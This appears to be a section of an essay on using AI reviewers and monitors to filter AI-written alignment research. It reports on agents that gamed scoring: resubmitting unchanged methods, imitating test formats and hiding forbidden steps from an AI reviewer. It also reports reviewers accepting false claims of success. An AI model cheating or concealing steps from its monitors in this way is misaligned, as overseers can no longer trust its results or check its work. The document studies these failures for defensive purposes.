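Anthropic's later experiment added AI pre-review. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. The agents proposed 1,601 methods.

Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method. The system froze the text so that the agent couldn't change its account after seeing the results. One AI monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using test data. Another compared the code with the paper and rejected the method if the two differed or if the paper left out an important detail. Any edit to the code after approval required a new review.

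A separate program then scored the trained model. It disqualified methods that clearly damaged general abilities, and it kept one test for each behaviour hidden from the agents. The top method for each of the ten behaviours beat the untrained model on the hidden test. This is good evidence that the methods did more than fit the tests the agents knew about.

After the runs, AI monitors searched the agents' full records for cheating and confirmed it in 39 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In 10, it had imitated the format of a test, and in 8, it had tried to hide a forbidden step from the AI reviewer. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the methods that the researchers reported came from these 39 cases.

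The monitors' miss rate is unknown, because nobody planted cheating for them to find. If they caught half the cases, there were about 78 in total. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote the methods, checked the code and confirmed the cheating, so cheating that it didn't recognise could have passed every stage. The hidden tests gave some protection, because a model's score on them didn't depend on Claude's opinion of the paper.

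Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their results may not apply to research without such tests. The tests are also only a proxy for how a model behaves in real use.

### Errors that look convincing

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that automating alignment research safely is possible but could fail in many ways. He expects empirical research to be easier to evaluate, and therefore to automate, than conceptual research. Empirical progress could then help with the conceptual questions. A filter that is good only at checking experiments would still be useful for this plan.

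A more pessimistic reader of *Can we safely automate alignment research* commented that progress in making AI more capable eventually shows up in objective measures such as revenue, but only fallible human judgement can evaluate alignment. In most fields, errors also come to light when later work fails, but Bowkis and colleagues warn that a mistaken conclusion that a model is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone finds the error. Few single papers would have that much influence, but the risk is a reason to care more about missed errors in alignment research than in ordinary conference papers.

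They also argue that an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot than a person's. Developers train models to produce work that people approve of, which removes only the mistakes that people notice. An AI may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. For example, an agent might put a test for secret scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. But once someone has noticed a mistake like this, a program can check every later submission for it.

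Confident write-ups can mislead AI reviewers too. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes seeing this with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. A second copy of the model described simple work reasonably well when Greenblatt told it not to trust existing descriptions. On harder work, it sometimes accepted false claims of success, occasionally even when its instructions named the exact kind of cheating to look for. Its ratings could also be a poor measure of progress, because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better. These are one user's impressions of older models. Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on similar tasks, but expected it to persist on work that is very hard to check.

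#### Judging arguments without knowing the answer

Conceptual questions have no answer key, but experts can still assess the arguments. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) collects short position texts on subjects such as AI safety, ethics and decision theory, along with objections to them. Experts rated how central, strong, correct and clear each objection was. Researchers can test an AI reviewer by comparing its ratings with the experts'.

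One of the positions is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The experts rated the strength of this objection at 0 to 0.1 out of 1, because the premise is only about what somebody believes. Claude Opus 4 rated its strength at 0.9 and its correctness at 1. A better objection is that the second premise is a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

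Newer models do better. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) combine an expanded version of the dataset with tests of logical consistency and decision theory. Random guessing scores 0, and they estimate that the best achievable score is about 91, because the experts' ratings contain some noise. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, so models released after August 2026 may be closer to 91.

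These scores may overstate how well a model would filter AI-written research. Cooper and colleagues note that the AI-written objections in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong. A model could therefore score well partly by recognising who wrote an objection, which wouldn't help when AI wrote everything in the queue. The results in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* are somewhat reassuring. Training a model on the experts' ratings mostly improved its ability to spot poor objections, many of them AI-written. The improvement persisted when the researchers had the objections reworded, so style can't explain all of it.

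Weakness on conceptual arguments would also affect which flawed papers get through. In the queue of 1,000, suppose that 120 of the 200 fatal flaws are in code or experiments and the other 80 are conceptual, and that the reviewer catches 95% of the first group and 45% of the second. It would catch 150 flaws, or 75%, but 44 of the 50 it missed would be conceptual. Adding a program that reruns the experiments could catch at most the other six.

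#### Sound papers, wrong conclusion

A filter that judges papers one at a time can't catch mistakes in how people combine them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. If each paper had a 20% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that all ten were wrong would be about one in ten million. If there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and all ten papers are wrong if it is, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Each paper might state its assumption clearly and pass review. Someone has to compare the assumptions across papers, and an AI could help by listing them.

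### Ordering the queue or rejecting from it

An AI reviewer could decide which papers people read first rather than which ones to reject. It would then only need to rank papers correctly, even if its scores were too high or too low overall. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), GPT's scores for ICLR 2026 papers had a correlation of 0.62 with the average human score, so it ranked the papers moderately well. But its scores averaged 6.8, while the human scores averaged 4.3. If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, rejecting every paper that scored below 5 would eliminate under 4% of papers using GPT's scores and nearly two-thirds using the human scores.

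Organisers could correct for this by rejecting the lowest-scoring fifth instead. That wouldn't help if the model ranks papers badly. In the same study, the scores from the two open models, Llama and Qwen, did not correlate significantly with human scores. *Pre-review to Peer review* (2025) found that most of the open models it tested judged highly rated papers fairly well but made more mistakes on papers that humans scored low, which are the ones a filter should catch.

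Better models may still rank papers too poorly to be used for automatic rejection. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), which used 504 papers from ICLR 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 71% of the time (an AUROC of 0.71). The illustrative reviewer in the queue calculation would have an AUROC of about 0.92 if the scores of sound and flawed papers followed bell curves of equal width.

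With an AUROC of 0.71 and the same 10% false-stop rate, a reviewer would catch only about 31% of the flawed papers and pass the other 138. But if experts read the 200 papers it rated worst, they would find about 80 flawed ones, compared with 40 in a random 200. So a reviewer too weak to reject papers could still double the number of flawed papers experts find. The comparison is rough because acceptance also depends on novelty and luck, and an AI reviewer may be better at detecting fatal flaws than at predicting a committee's decision.

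If an AI ranks papers for expert review and the experts never reach the end of the queue, the lowest-ranked papers are effectively rejected. Reserving some of the experts' time for randomly chosen papers would give every submission a chance of being read.

### Other safeguards

Any code submitted with a paper should have to run from a clean copy and reproduce the paper's main numbers before a language model reviews the paper. The strongest version of this check also uses data the author has never seen, since the agents in Anthropic's first experiment could exploit almost anything they could query. Hard limits need some margin for noise. In a larger run by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, agents tried to make a model safer in ten ways at once, and a check rejected methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring method closed 48% of the safety gap but failed this check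 badly. The best method that passed closed 22%, but it met the limit so narrowly that a slightly different measurement could have disqualified it.

**Limits on resubmission.** An AI author can revise a rejected paper until it passes, without fixing the flaw. If each attempt had an independent 25% chance of getting past the reviewer, about 153 of the 200 flawed papers (76%) would pass within five attempts. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but the author would also learn from each rejection. A limit would have to be strict, because Wen and colleagues found that capping how often agents could submit for scoring suppressed their shortcuts only at around ten submissions in hundreds of hours.

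Using a reviewer from another company's model family is easy, but evidence on correlated errors suggests it gives only modest protection. It would be better to choose the second reviewer by testing which candidate catches the largest number of flawed papers that the first one missed.

The organisers could keep measuring the reviewer's recall by slipping papers with known flaws into the queue. If they planted 50 and the reviewer caught 38, its estimated recall would be 76%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 63% to 86%. Natural flaws, especially conceptual ones, may be harder to find than planted ones. Bowkis and colleagues suggest also testing the reviewer on completed research projects that are too recent for the model to have learned the results in training. They also propose exercises in which one team has an AI hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them.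 An AI that deliberately tried to deceive its reviewer could be much harder to catch than one that makes honest mistakes, so recall on ordinary errors would be weak evidence of recall on deliberate ones.

**Human audits.** People can read the papers that the AI reviewer stopped, a random sample of those it passed, or both. The table applies these options to the illustrative queue with one AI reviewer. It uses the 2.2 hours per project that the interpretability experts needed and assumes, optimistically, that people always judge correctly:

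| Papers that people read | Hours | Flawed papers that get through | Sound papers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | 80 |
| The 230 stopped papers | 506 | 50 | 0 |
| The 230 stopped papers and 100 of the passed ones | 726 | About 44 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | 2,200 | 0 | 0 |

Reading the stopped papers recovers all 80 sound ones for less than a quarter of the work of reading everything. The random sample catches only six or seven flawed papers, but it gives an estimate of how many remain. The auditors should read the sampled papers without the AI's comments, which could narrow what they look for and bias the estimate.

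A sample of 100 papers can reveal a filter that is failing badly, but it can't reliably distinguish between two good ones. After a second AI reviewer has screened the papers, the auditors would expect to find about two flawed papers in 100 if the reviewers' misses were independent, and about five if the reviewers tended to miss the same flaws. Chance could easily hide that difference, so the organisers would need to combine audits over several rounds.
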